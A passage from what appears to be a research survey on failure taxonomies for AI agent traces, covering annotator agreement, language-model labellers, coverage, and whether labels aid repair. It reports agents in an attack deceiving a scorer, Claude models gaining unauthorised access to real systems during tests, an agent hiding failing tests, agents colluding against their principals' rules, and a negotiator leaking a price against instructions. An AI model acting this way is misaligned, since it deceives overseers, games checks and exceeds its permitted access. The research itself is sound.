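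Even the later account is uncertain. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the scorer. Transcripts can support little more than a judgement about how the agents' motives appeared.

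Some schemes avoid the problem by defining their categories without reference to motive. The risk register's categories, for example, depend only on whether there was an outside trigger. Mittal and colleagues' definition of "deceptive optimisation" requires only apparent success that misses the user's aim, although the name suggests intent. Behaviour is also easier to search for than motive. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the scan had missed, and published an assessment of the models' alignment in all four.

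It is better to label the behaviour, record the agent's stated reason separately, and treat motive as a hypothesis to test. For step 7, a developer could lock the test files and rerun the task several times. An agent that then reported the failing tests would need a different fix from one that looked for another way to hide them.

Such tests can also show that a model's behaviour depends on the conditions around it. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt. An annotator who labelled the model "malicious" would miss this effect. METR could not run these tests on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

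## Whether readers agree on the labels

Labelling behaviour instead of motive removes one source of dispute, but annotators can still disagree about behaviour. Step 5 of the example run could be needless repetition or a reasonable retry. If annotators often disagree about such steps, a count of repeated steps depends partly on who did the counting.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of decisions on which two annotators agree. It can mislead because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two people who rarely mark anything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

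κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each annotator marked traces at random but at their own usual rate. Suppose two annotators look for one failure mode in 100 traces:

| | Second annotator marks it | Second annotator does not |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator marks it** | 2 | 1 |
| **First annotator does not** | 2 | 95 |

The two readers agree on 97 of the 100 traces, so pₒ is 0.97. The first reader marks 3% of traces and the second marks 4%. By chance, both would mark a trace 0.03 × 0.04 = 0.12% of the time, and neither would mark it 0.97 × 0.96 = 93.12% of the time, so pₑ is about 0.932. Kappa is therefore (0.97 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or about 0.56.

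Kappa is low because the annotators agreed on only two of the five traces that either of them marked. If they had both marked the same 48 traces, both left another 49 unmarked, and still disagreed on three, they would still have agreed on 97% of the traces, but kappa would have been 0.94.

This explains how reviewers can agree on almost every label and still have a modest kappa. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that diagnose faults in microservices, the small programs that together make up a large application. Two reviewers checked 180 failure labels and agreed on 97.2% of their decisions, yet kappa was 0.53. These figures are possible only if both reviewers accepted 172 labels, both rejected three, and they disagreed about five. Kappa therefore depends heavily on the eight labels that at least one reviewer rejected. If the reviewers had agreed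 to reject just one of the five disputed labels, kappa would have been about 0.66.

The reviewers were also accepting or rejecting labels that someone else had assigned. A reviewer may accept a plausible label even if they would have chosen a different one, so neither figure shows how often two people labelling independently would agree. Lu and colleagues tested that on 154 failed runs, where two authors independently chose identical sets of codes for 144. But the same two had developed the codebook together from failed runs, which probably made agreement easier.

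Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more annotators. Observed agreement is the share of annotator pairs that agree, averaged over all cases, and chance agreement depends on how often the annotators as a group used each category.

### What the published values measure

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report Fleiss' kappa for SymFail, a collection of 536 failed multi-agent runs they built to test repair methods. Its four categories come from MAST: breaking a task constraint, repetition or stalled progress, an unresolved problem during the run, and a mismatch between plan, action and outcome.

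The table compares SymFail with three taxonomies from earlier sections. All the values measure agreement between people, but the annotators had different tasks and preparation.

| Study | What people labelled | Preparation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, MAST | traces from the collection used to build it, five per round | three experts discussed disagreements and rewrote definitions between rounds | 0.88 |
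| Cemri and colleagues, unseen systems | traces from two systems not used to build MAST | finished definitions | 0.79 |
| Gao and colleagues, draft of Act·onomy | 15 sentences from research papers | two authors, after a practice batch | 0.53 for actions, 0.48 for sub-actions |
| Gao and colleagues, final version | 20 new sentences from papers | the same authors, after 1.5 hours of discussion and new boundary rules | 0.87 for actions, 0.72 for sub-actions |
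| Gao and colleagues, traces | 90 quotations from traces | final version | 0.81 for actions, 0.44 for sub-actions, 0.27 for leaf categories |
| Li and colleagues, pilot | early cases | draft codebook | about 0.3–0.4 |
| Li and colleagues, final test | 150 failure episodes from GitHub | a second annotator trained on other cases and did not see the first one's labels | 0.65–0.71, depending on the dimension |
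| Luan and colleagues, SymFail | 536 failed runs | three annotators trained on reference examples and practice traces | 0.62 for the main category, 0.374 for repeated or stalled progress (both Fleiss') |

Discussion has a large effect on agreement. Agreement on Act·onomy's actions rose from 0.53 to 0.87 after annotators discussed them for an hour and a half, and Li and colleagues also started with poor agreement in their pilot. Some of this improvement comes from the codebook, since a written boundary rule helps anyone who reads it later. The rest may come from the annotators' memory of how they settled similar cases, which a new team adopting the taxonomy would not have. The fairest test is to give the written codebook to somebody who missed the discussions. The final test by Li and colleagues comes closest to that, so its values of 0.65 to 0.71 are probably a better guide to what a new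 team could expect than MAST's 0.88.

High kappa values from small samples are uncertain. With 20 sentences and chance agreement of roughly 20%, a kappa of 0.87 means that the annotators agreed on about 18, and one more disagreement would lower it to about 0.8. The MAST sample is also small. Cemri and colleagues released 21 traces labelled by three experts, but 15 came from the rounds of discussion, which leaves only six for the test on unseen systems. Each trace provides 14 yes-or-no judgements, but one unusual trace could affect many of them at once.

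Coarse categories are easier to agree on. On the quotations from traces, agreement fell from 0.81 with Act·onomy's 10 actions to 0.27 with its 120 leaf categories, where the two annotators chose the same label 30% of the time. This weakens the finding about runs in which SWE-agent states that it cannot test a change and submits it anyway. That finding depends on leaf labels, so another annotator might have counted different runs.

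The number of categories only partly explains how well annotators agree. Li and colleagues got 0.65 with 65 types of failure, not much lower than the 0.69 they got with five stages. Their GitHub records often quote the error message or describe the fix, while an annotator reading an agent's reasoning has to infer what it was doing. Act·onomy's sub-actions show the same difference, with agreement of 0.72 on researchers' descriptions of behaviour and 0.44 on quotations from the behaviour itself.

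Many tests also spare annotators the hardest part of the work, which is finding the passage to label. In the test by Li and colleagues, for example, the episodes were already separate. SymFail's annotators had to find the failure themselves, and all three chose the same point in the trace in 74% of runs. They agreed on the point, the main category and the full set of categories in only 39%.

### The trouble with repetition

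Repeated or stalled progress, the category with a kappa of 0.374, combines step repetition and not recognising when to stop, two of MAST's most common modes. It is difficult to decide when repetition becomes a fault, even though anyone can see that two calls are identical.

Under SymFail's rule, the label applies only if the agent repeats itself after the trace has established that its current plan cannot succeed. One justified retry doesn't count, and neither does a retry with new parameters. This excludes step 6 of the example run, where the agent corrected the path. Step 5 is harder to classify. An annotator who thinks the error message established that the plan could not succeed would mark it, but one who allows every agent a second attempt would not. The rule could define an unchanged call after a "path not found" error as always unjustified, but it would need similar clauses for timeouts,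 busy services and many other errors.

A fourth annotator made the final decision on every SymFail run and could overrule the other three. They added the repetition category in 86 cases where none of the others had used it. They also seem to have changed many of the main category labels. The first three annotators' agreement figures imply that they put at least 73% of their labels in one main category, but no category has more than 38% of the final labels. The fourth annotator may have been right, because they had seen the complete trace and everyone's evidence. But the published kappa measures agreement among the first three, and nobody measured whether a second adjudicator would have made the same changes.

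### Language models as annotators

Careful human labelling is slow. Patronus AI's *Introducing TRAIL* gives a figure of 110 minutes per trace, and at that rate MAST's 1,642 traces would take about 3,000 hours. Most large collections therefore use a language model to label traces, and its labels need to be checked against human labels.

Cemri and colleagues compared the labels of o1, the model that labelled the MAST collection, with those of their experts. With only the definitions, o1's agreement with the experts was 0.58, measured by kappa. With some labelled examples in the prompt, kappa rose to 0.77 and accuracy from 89% to 94%. High accuracy was easy to achieve, because the published figures imply that a failure mode was present in only about one decision in six, so a program that never marked anything would have been right about 84% of the time. Even with examples, o1 missed 23% of the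 modes that the experts marked, and the experts had not marked about 17% of the modes that o1 did. MAST's totals are useful for finding the common modes, but small differences between modes could come from o1's labelling.

TRAIL sets a harder task, because the model must locate each error as well as categorise it. When Deshpande and colleagues released it in 2025, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint accuracy (getting both the location and the category right) of 11%. It scored 18% on the web-search traces and 5% on the software traces. Some traces were too long for the models to read in one piece.

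Later systems do better, partly because they no longer judge a whole trace in one reading. *AgentCompass* (2025) reports that its system found 65.7% of error locations in the web-search traces, compared with 54.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AgentCompass system found only 25.0% in the software traces.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) turns each TRAIL category into a yes-or-no criterion, such as "the trace contains no formatting error". One model searches the trace and proposes claims, each with a pointer to its source. A separate check retrieves the source and rejects any claim the source does not support. The system accepts a verdict only if verified claims justify it. It did better than TRAIL's own judging method and a rival verifier, Gandalf, on all three of the benchmark's measures: naming the categories of error, locating the errors, and doing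 both at once.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare because "joint accuracy" has two meanings. Sanayei and colleagues define it as the share of annotated errors that the system correctly identifies. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the share of the errors the system reports that match an annotation. If annotators marked six errors in a trace and a system reported three, two of them correctly, the system would score 33% by the first definition and 67% by the second. The second definition favours systems that report only obvious errors.

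Old models remain a poor choice for locating errors in traces. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), GPT-4o received the name, status and attributes of each step in 143 TRAIL traces and had to find the error. It came within two steps in 18% of traces but never chose the exact step. Always guessing the middle of the trace was right 10% of the time on the web-search traces and 3% on the software traces.

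Models do much better when the question is specific. Sanayei and colleagues also tested their system on 2,586 criteria that people had judged in 100 runs by a personal assistant. One criterion was whether the agent consulted a particular bank account before reporting a total. The system's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.96 for criteria that people had judged unmet. A method that read only the agent's final response scored 0.65 with the same model. For the example run, a model is much more likely to answer "did the agent edit a test file?" correctly than "did the agent deviate from its goal?"

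### Models against experts, and against each other

Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, tested a model that checks medical discussions between agents for ten failure modes. Three medical experts judged 400 cases and agreed with one another at a Fleiss' kappa of 0.631. The model agreed with their majority vote at a kappa of 0.730. A majority of three is a steadier standard than any one person, so the higher kappa doesn't show that the model is more reliable than the experts.

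Zhu and colleagues report that the model caught 96.5% of real failures (its sensitivity), missing only six and raising 48 false alarms. The sensitivity depends on how they chose the cases. For each mode, they took 20 cases that the model had flagged and 20 that it had not, but most failures are much rarer than this even split suggests. Suppose the model flags 50 cases out of 1,000 and errs at the same rates, so that 24% of its flags are wrong and it misses a failure in 3% of the cases it passes. It would correctly flag 38 failures and miss about 28, a sensitivity of roughly 57%. A team that wants to find nearly every instance of a rare failure should therefore also check a large sample of the cases the model passed.

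Some researchers use several models and treat their agreement as a sign of quality. Gao and colleagues had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro apply Act·onomy to ten traces. On the 523 passages that all three models picked out, Fleiss' kappa was 0.76 for actions and 0.65 for leaf categories. On a separate set of 36 quotations, the models' agreement with a person was 0.66 to 0.79 for actions but only 0.27 to 0.33 for leaf categories.

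The models therefore agreed with each other about fine distinctions far more than they agreed with a person, and more than two people agreed with each other. They may apply the written definitions more literally than people do, which would be an advantage. They may also have learned similar habits from similar training text, in which case a third model would add little independent evidence. With only 36 quotations, it is hard to tell which explanation is right. An expert who doesn't know which labels came from models could settle some of the disputed passages.

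Agreement between a person and a model can also be misleadingly high. Li and colleagues report a kappa of 0.81 between their main annotator and DeepSeek-V3.1 on GitHub failure names, compared with 0.65 between two people on a sample of failure types, possibly because language models also suggested candidate labels during annotation. A person who has seen a suggestion is more likely to choose it, so the person's labels and the model's are no longer independent.

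### Reliable labels can still be wrong

High agreement shows that annotators can apply a category consistently, but not that the category describes a real cause or is useful. Two people would agree perfectly on whether a trace has more than 20 steps, but knowing this would rarely help a developer decide what to fix. They might also agree that an agent repeated a step and accept MAST's heading of "system design issues", even if a better model would have avoided the repetition.

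Trying to increase agreement can make a taxonomy less useful. The easiest way to raise kappa is to merge or remove the categories that annotators find difficult, but developers may need some of those categories to choose a repair.

Low agreement is still a serious problem, because if only one label applies to a passage, annotators who choose different labels cannot all be right. It also limits how a team can use the label counts. Act·onomy's actions are reliable enough to compare agents, while its leaf categories are better for suggesting which passages to read. Disagreements can also help a team find vague definitions or traces that lack the evidence to decide on a label.

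Kappa also measures agreement only on a fixed list of categories, so two annotators using MAST could agree on every label in the example run and both leave out the outdated note.

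## Coverage, and fixed against system-specific taxonomies

MAST has no category that fits the outdated note in the example run well. One missing case is weak evidence against a taxonomy, so researchers try to measure coverage, the share of real cases that its categories can describe. They can apply the finished taxonomy to new cases, count the cases that fit no category, or map it onto another taxonomy and look for gaps.

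### New cases and cases that fit nowhere

A fair test of coverage uses cases that were not used to build the taxonomy, and keeps the categories fixed while annotators apply them. Li and colleagues froze their 65 failure types and then searched for research papers published between July 2025 and September 2026. They found 12 suitable papers describing 69 failures, 68 of which fitted an existing type. The exception, which they call context collapse, may need its own type.

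With so few records, the true share that fit none of the types could be as high as about 8%. The 65 types also include general labels, which can cover cases that no more specific type fits.

Annotators who have seen a list of categories may also overlook whatever is not on it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy built from 3,211 failed debates, in which several agents exchange answers over at least two rounds. To guard against such oversights, the researchers had three annotators read each of 200 failed debates and describe what had gone wrong before seeing any categories. When the researchers matched these descriptions to the taxonomy, a specific label fitted 93.4% of the errors, and one of the six broad headings fitted 98.1%.

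While building the taxonomy, they also let the labelling model answer "unmapped", and treated unmapped cases as gaps to fill. Without that option, an annotator has to force every case into some category, so the count of misfits is zero even if the taxonomy is poor.

Pitre and colleagues then drew random samples of traces and checked how many of the finished categories appeared in each. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad category but only 80.8% of the 26 most specific labels. That share rose to 95.4% with 500 traces and 99.2% with 2,000. The last labels to appear were very rare. For example, sycophancy occurred in only one trace, which a random sample of 500 would miss 84% of the time.

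Experts built MAST by reading 150 traces. A failure that occurs in one run in a hundred has a 22% chance of not appearing in 150 random runs, so even when new traces stop adding failures to the list, it can still lack some that a busy system produces every day.

Coverage also depends on which cases the researchers sample. The debates hardly involved files or lasting memory, so a taxonomy could cover nearly all the errors in them and still have no category for the outdated note.

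### Mapping GitHub failures onto MAST

Li and colleagues looked for a MAST counterpart for each of their 65 types. The types without one contained 63% of their GitHub episodes and 67% of their records from research papers.

Mapping whole types is crude, because some cases within a type may fit MAST while others don't. They therefore also inspected 50 random episodes individually, and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. The mapping by type had predicted 33. Both methods suggest that MAST cannot express most of these failures, but they agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes, a kappa of about 0.32.

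Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in subject. Almost half of the GitHub episodes began outside the agent, for example with a service outage, while MAST came from a study of how teams of agents fail. Every MAST mode corresponds to at least one of the 65 types, but MAST draws finer distinctions between coordination failures. Developers whose agents misunderstand one another could therefore lose useful detail by switching from MAST to the longer list.

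### Agents that serve different principals

The agents in MAST work together on one job for one user. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that act for different people or organisations, called principals. For example, a buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent, each with documents, tools and instructions that the other cannot see.

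They recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, including legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations. From these they derived 20 failure modes and matched each to the closest mode in MAST. Seven had no match:

| Failure mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only if the task mentions what the other one holds |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent concludes that it cannot do something because one route is blocked, although another would work |
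| Confident false missing | An agent reports a document as unavailable when an agent it never asked has it |
| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two sides file records that disagree when the rules require them to match |
| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace an action back to the instruction that authorised it |
| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents coordinate to defeat rules that their principals rely on |
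| Temporal-validity failure | An agent acts on an approval or policy outside the period when it is valid |

In one legal task, the lead agent listed an expert's report as "not provided". Another agent held the report, but the lead had not contacted any of the three agents available to it. In a different task, an agent with web access told its team that it had none, because its built-in browsing tool had refused two requests. Another agent used the command line instead and found the answer.

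Two other modes reverse or change the meaning of a MAST mode. MAST treats withholding information as a failure, but a negotiator should withhold the lowest price it would accept. In one lease negotiation, the seller's agent disclosed that price, $350,000, against its instructions while confirming the agreed terms.

Shekkizhar and colleagues call their mapping approximate, and parts of it are debatable. Undiscovered capability doesn't require a second principal, since an agent working alone can also give up after trying one blocked tool. They find no counterpart for MAST's step repetition because, they say, it presupposes a shared process. Yet they describe agents that repeatedly ask a colleague for something it has already said is unavailable.

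They also deliberately left out general model errors, so a gap in a mapping can reflect a taxonomy's scope rather than an oversight. Even this list has no category that exactly fits the outdated note. The closest is temporal-validity failure, which covers lapsed permissions and policies but not facts that have changed.

### Deriving codes from one system's traces

If each new setting reveals failures that earlier lists lack, a team could give up on a general list and write one for its own system. AdaMAST, which Cemri and colleagues published in July 2026, automates this. Nobody writes codes or labels traces by hand. The only fixed part is a set of three axes, which separate failures of the system as a whole, failures of one agent's role, and failures of knowledge about the task's domain. The method works roughly as follows:

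1. A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the domain and its common errors.
2. It works out what roles the agents play, and an ordinary program flags patterns such as loops, refusals and tool errors.
3. It proposes codes for each axis in turn.
4. It removes duplicates across the axes and checks that each code has a proper name and sits on the right axis.
5. It looks for remaining overlaps and gaps and repairs them.
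6. Four models test the result on five traces held back for the purpose.

In the final test, the four models look for errors separately and keep those that at least two of them found. They assign each error to an axis and then to a code, and discuss their disagreements. AdaMAST accepts the taxonomy if the average kappa between pairs of models reaches 0.75 and coverage reaches 0.70. If not, it merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

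Before this test, the median list shrank from 24 proposed codes to 20 across 203 recorded uses. The lists differ between systems. The list for a university mathematics system has 13 codes, including one for stopping a derivation halfway and giving an intermediate number as the answer. The system's agents have no specialised roles, so none of the codes concern roles. The list for a programming system with solvers, reviewers and classifiers has 25 codes, 13 of them about roles.

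The test is easier to pass than a kappa of 0.75 suggests. It measures agreement on broad areas, not individual codes, and only for errors that at least two models noticed. A taxonomy can also pass even if it fails to cover almost a third of the errors. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test doesn't show the codes are correct.

### How much derived lists differ, and how well they fit

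To compare the lists for different domains, Cemri and colleagues used Jaccard overlap, the number of codes in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap between lists of codes was 0.14 across six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated market. Two lists of 20 codes that share 5 have this overlap, because they contain 35 different codes between them and 5/35 is 0.14. A quarter of each list also appears in the other, which is more than 0.14 might suggest. When the researchers reduced the codes to general families, such as looping or breaking a format rule, the average rose to 0.50, which is the overlap between two lists of 12 families that share 8.

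The AdaMAST paper argues that if a fixed checklist were enough, the method would keep producing it. But part of the difference between the lists arises because the method is designed to produce codes specific to each domain and role. Only 35 of the 126 codes in the six lists describe the system as a whole. For those codes, the average overlap between lists is 0.47, and the lists for science questions and the simulated market have the same system-level codes.

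The model could also give the same failure different names in different lists. One baseline would be the overlap between two lists derived from separate samples of the same system's traces. If that overlap were also low, inconsistent naming would partly explain the overlap of 0.14.

A more informative test measured agreement with human experts on 117 traces from TRAIL, which the experts had labelled with TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories. Four models labelled these traces with the same prompts, using either TRAIL's categories or 29 codes that AdaMAST had derived without access to the experts' labels. Agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with the derived codes.

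Both figures measure agreement on three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system errors. On TRAIL's specific categories, kappa was only about 0.34. Kappa also depends on how many of the four models must report an error before it counts. With the derived codes, it was 0.682 if one model was enough, 0.500 if two had to agree and 0.307 if three did. When two had to agree, requiring the models to cite evidence and discuss their labels raised kappa from 0.500 to 0.725.

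Of the 29 derived codes, 28 correspond to a category in TRAIL's hand-made list, often as a narrower version of it. For example, TRAIL's "tool output misinterpretation" covers separate derived codes for misreading an image and for extracting the wrong piece of text. The improvement therefore probably came from narrower descriptions, which models may find easier to match to a trace, rather than from covering more failures.

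### The case for each, and a compromise

*ProbeAgent* (2026) compares the two approaches on 961 failures. Eight fixed categories, such as incomplete work, gave broad coverage, while descriptions derived from the failures distinguished more specific mechanisms. One describes an agent that is asked for a JSON file but keeps researching until the run ends and never creates it. That is much more useful to a developer than "incomplete work". But *ProbeAgent* generated 536 descriptions from 1,244 failures, and such a long list is a poor basis for comparing agents.

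The main reason to keep a fixed list is to compare systems with each other and over time. A team that derives new codes every year can't easily tell whether its agent has improved. A fixed list can also help a team notice failures it has missed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an early taxonomy that omitted the failures that dominated a project's traces, even though public taxonomies covered related categories. It recommends building a taxonomy from one's own traces, but acknowledges that no controlled result shows that this improves an agent system.

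Derived codes can carry assumptions from the tasks that produced them. One list that AdaMAST derived from coding runs includes "patch lacks test updates", which marks a change to a program's behaviour with no matching change to its tests. That code is reasonable for most programming work, but in the example run it could count against an agent that left the test files alone as the user had asked.

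As a compromise, teams can share the top level of a taxonomy and add their own codes below it. Gao and colleagues designed Act·onomy for this. Users add new codes to a local copy, usually at the most specific level, and can submit those of wider interest for the next public release.

The team in the example run might add the failure code "follows an outdated note", while a team with a shopping agent might add "quotes an expired price". If both codes sit under "acts on outdated information", each team has a code specific enough to guide a repair, and the two can compare totals for the shared heading. Pitre and colleagues' samples support this arrangement, since broad categories appeared quickly while new specific labels kept turning up.

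Agreeing on the headings is difficult, since MAST, TRAIL and AgentErrorTaxonomy put the same steps of the example run under different ones. AdaMAST's three axes are also a shared top level, but when Cemri and colleagues used the full taxonomy and a flat list to guide automatic changes to agents, the full taxonomy did not clearly beat the flat list. It led by 3.3 percentage points on mathematics, which is one problem in a set of 30, and by 1.7 points on science questions. Neither difference was conclusive. The axes might still help people compare systems, which this experiment did not test.

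### How categories age

Better models can make some categories rare and others more important. Potts and Sudhof found failures in 41.7% of a set of older ChatGPT conversations, but in under 10% when newer models answered the same requests. The newer models were better at managing the flow of a conversation and anticipating what users needed. Two problems became more prominent: giving users more than they asked for, and failing because the system could not do what was asked. Longer answers and higher expectations may explain this change.

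Such changes are easy to misread when researchers report each type as a share of all failures. If a type grows from 5% to 15% of failures while the overall failure rate falls from 41.7% to 10%, it has still become rarer, going from about 2.1 to 1.5 per 100 conversations.

The stage at which runs fail can also differ between model versions. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents on long security tasks, found that Gemini 2.5 mostly failed before observing the state of the system it was working on, while Gemini 3.7 usually got that far but often failed later.

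A harness can change even faster than a model. Cemri and colleagues followed a mathematics system while a program repeatedly rewrote it. By the 92nd round, 12 of the 28 codes in its taxonomy had stopped occurring. The number of labels per round stayed roughly constant, but the severity-weighted total fell by 23%. A team that wants a short list could archive unused codes instead of deleting them, which would make it easier to notice if an old failure returned in a later version.

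### Revising a taxonomy

A maintained taxonomy needs a rule for when to add a category. *BenchTrace* (2026) lets annotators propose a new failure type with a one-sentence definition, but requires a review before the type is added. Li and colleagues added a type only when several GitHub records showed the same mechanism and no existing type matched it. This rule keeps one-off cases off the list, but it might also leave a rare and serious failure without a category for a long time.

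*When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), a study of silent failures in one working agent system, uses a simpler rule, splitting a class or adding a new one when two consecutive incidents match no class. Its five classes did not change over the last nine incidents, but this is weak evidence that the list is complete. Even if one incident in five fitted no class, there would be about a 75% chance of nine incidents passing without two misfits in a row. The study also states that it can include only failures somebody eventually noticed.

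Any change to a taxonomy affects how old counts can be compared with new ones. If a team splits "repeats a step" into "repeats a failed call" and "redoes finished work", it can still add the two new totals and compare the sum with last year's figure. If it instead moves some "repeats a step" cases to "ignores an error message", the old and new totals no longer measure the same thing, and the team has to relabel the old traces to compare them.

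In *Taxi* (2026), a tool for analysing large collections of traces, a user copies the published taxonomy into a draft, edits or merges its categories, and publishes the result as a new version. The tool then automatically reassigns every step in the project to the new categories. Li and colleagues likewise went back over their earlier records after every change.

When a language model assigns the labels, its instructions need revising too. In *AgentRx*, adding a category means writing new checklist questions and adding them to the judging model's prompt. A team that compares failure counts over several years should therefore record which version of the taxonomy, which prompt and which model produced each label. Otherwise, an apparent fall in repeated steps might only mean that a new model applies the definition more strictly.

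## Whether classification helps to find and repair failures

A label such as "follows an outdated note" helps a developer if it leads to a better repair than the developer would have made without it. A fair test would give two repairers, people or programs, the same failed runs, the same evidence from the traces and the same number of attempts, but show the category labels to only one of them. For the example run, both might learn that the agent edited the module named in an old note without checking it, but only one would also see the label "acts on outdated information". If the repairer with the labels fixed more runs, that would show that the labels helped.

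Few experiments come close to this. Most compare results with a taxonomy-based tool to results with no help, so a gain could come from the labels, the careful reading of traces that produced them, or an extra attempt.

### Repairs chosen with a taxonomy in hand

Cemri and colleagues used MAST to guide two changes to ChatDev, the simulated software company, and tested them on 32 programming tasks. In the traces, the agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed, which counts as disobeying a role in MAST. The researchers rewrote the prompts so that only a superior could end a conversation, and told the testing agent to look for edge cases. ChatDev's success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or from 8 tasks to 11.

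The other change made the workflow a loop that ends only when the chief technology officer confirms that the program satisfies every review, or when it reaches a maximum number of rounds. This version succeeded on 13 tasks (40.6%), a gain of 15.6 points. It is unclear what produced the gain, because the paper's main text attributes it to an added check on the task's overall goal, while the appendix describes the loop. On HumanEval, an older set of short programming problems, the first change raised the score from 89.6% to 90.3%, and the second raised it to 91.5%.

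Five more successes in 32 tasks could be due to chance. A bigger problem is that the case study has no comparison in which someone chose repairs for ChatDev without the taxonomy. An engineer reading the same traces would probably have noticed an agent cutting discussions short, and another round of review is an obvious change to try on any unreliable system. The changes may have worked, but the case study doesn't show that MAST helped anyone choose them.

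Cemri and colleagues also used MAST to evaluate the repairs. They counted failure labels before and after each change and concluded that reorganising the agents worked better than rewriting the prompts in both ChatDev and AG2. AG2's accuracy doesn't support this. With GPT-4, AG2 reached 89.75% with a rewritten prompt that added a verification section and 85.5% with reorganised agents, so choosing a repair by label counts would have meant solving fewer problems. With GPT-4o, the two repairs were almost equally accurate.

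### Labels in an automatic search

Programs can also repair agent systems, which makes controlled comparisons easier. In the AdaMAST paper, Cemri and colleagues used a search program in which a language model rewrites an agent system's code, an evaluator scores the new version, and the program picks promising versions to rewrite again. The experiment gave the rewriting model either the program's usual free-text reflection or a diagnosis of the failed runs that listed the failure codes found, with quotations from the traces. AdaMAST had derived these codes from the system's earlier runs.

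| Benchmark | Problems | Before the search | Free-text reflection | Labelled diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (competitive programming) | 132 | 20.8% | 26.0% | 32.7% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 655 | 84.6% | 87.9% | 91.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 21.3% | 35.0% | 42.5% |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 30 | 39.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| DROP (reasoning about passages) | 30 | 80.3% | 88.2% | 91.7% |

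The labelled diagnosis scored higher than the default reflection on all five benchmarks, by 3.5 to 7.5 points. The two largest comparisons were each run only once, but the labelled diagnosis scored higher in all four repetitions on TheoremQA and in four of five on DROP, with one tie. When the researchers repeated the comparison on four of the benchmarks with a Gemini model, the labelled diagnosis scored higher on each, by 0.6 to 15 points. It therefore probably helps more than the default reflection.

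The run on OlympiadBench illustrates how a label can lead to a repair. One label marked a coordinating agent that combined conflicting answers from several solvers. In a later version of the system, the verifier raised the score of answers that passed, instead of simply accepting or rejecting answers. The system's score on the practice problems rose at that point, although the researchers don't treat this as proof that the label caused the improvement.

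The two searches also differed in ways other than the labels. According to the paper's appendix, the free-text reflection on OlympiadBench was based only on the previous version's score, while the labelled diagnosis included quotes from the failed runs. That evidence could have helped even without labels. The free-text search also ended at round 26, while the labelled search continued to round 97. By round 26 the labelled search had solved 40% of the 20 practice problems and the free-text search 30%, but the labelled search gained another 15 percentage points in later rounds.

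A smaller experiment in the same paper is much closer to the fair test. The researchers gave the rewriting model the same material from the failed TheoremQA runs in three forms. Over three searches with each form, average accuracy was 56.7% with the codes, 61.1% with a prose summary and 56.7% with raw excerpts from the traces. Individual searches ranged from 50.0% to 70.0%, so these averages don't show that any form is better. Cemri and colleagues accept this, and argue that the codes are valuable because they can be derived once and used many times, not because of how they are written.

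The position of the feedback may matter more than its form. In single searches on TheoremQA, accuracy was 63.3% when the diagnosis followed the evaluation results in the prompt, 53.3% when it appeared as comments in the code and 46.7% when it was in the general instructions. The choice of codes seemed to make a modest difference. On MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 37.8% with codes derived for that benchmark, 35.6% with codes derived for mathematics and 33.3% with codes derived for competitive programming. These gaps amount to fewer than two of the 40 problems.

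### Checks while the agent is working

A taxonomy can also help an agent to correct itself before it finishes. Cemri and colleagues had agents pause at set points, look through their recent steps for failures, and repair any they found. They used 50 software problems and two harnesses, SWE-agent with GPT-5 and Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5:

| What guided the check | SWE-agent, 50 runs | Claude Code, 150 runs |
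|---|---|---|
| No added check | 50% | 64.0% |
| Free-text reflection | 60% | not tested |
| MAST's 14 modes | 68% | 67.3% |
| Codes derived by AdaMAST | 70% | 70.7% |

The SWE-agent results are more informative because the agent paused at the same three points (after exploring the project, after its first edits and before submitting) whether it reflected in free text or with a list of codes. The agent solved five more problems with free-text reflection than with none, another four when it used MAST's modes instead, and one more when derived codes replaced those modes. These differences are too small to be reliable. A comparison of separate groups would need about 350 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise in success rate from 60% to 70%.

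A list of failure modes also shows the agent what to look for. A paragraph of ordinary advice on the same points might have worked as well as the codes, but the experiment didn't test this.

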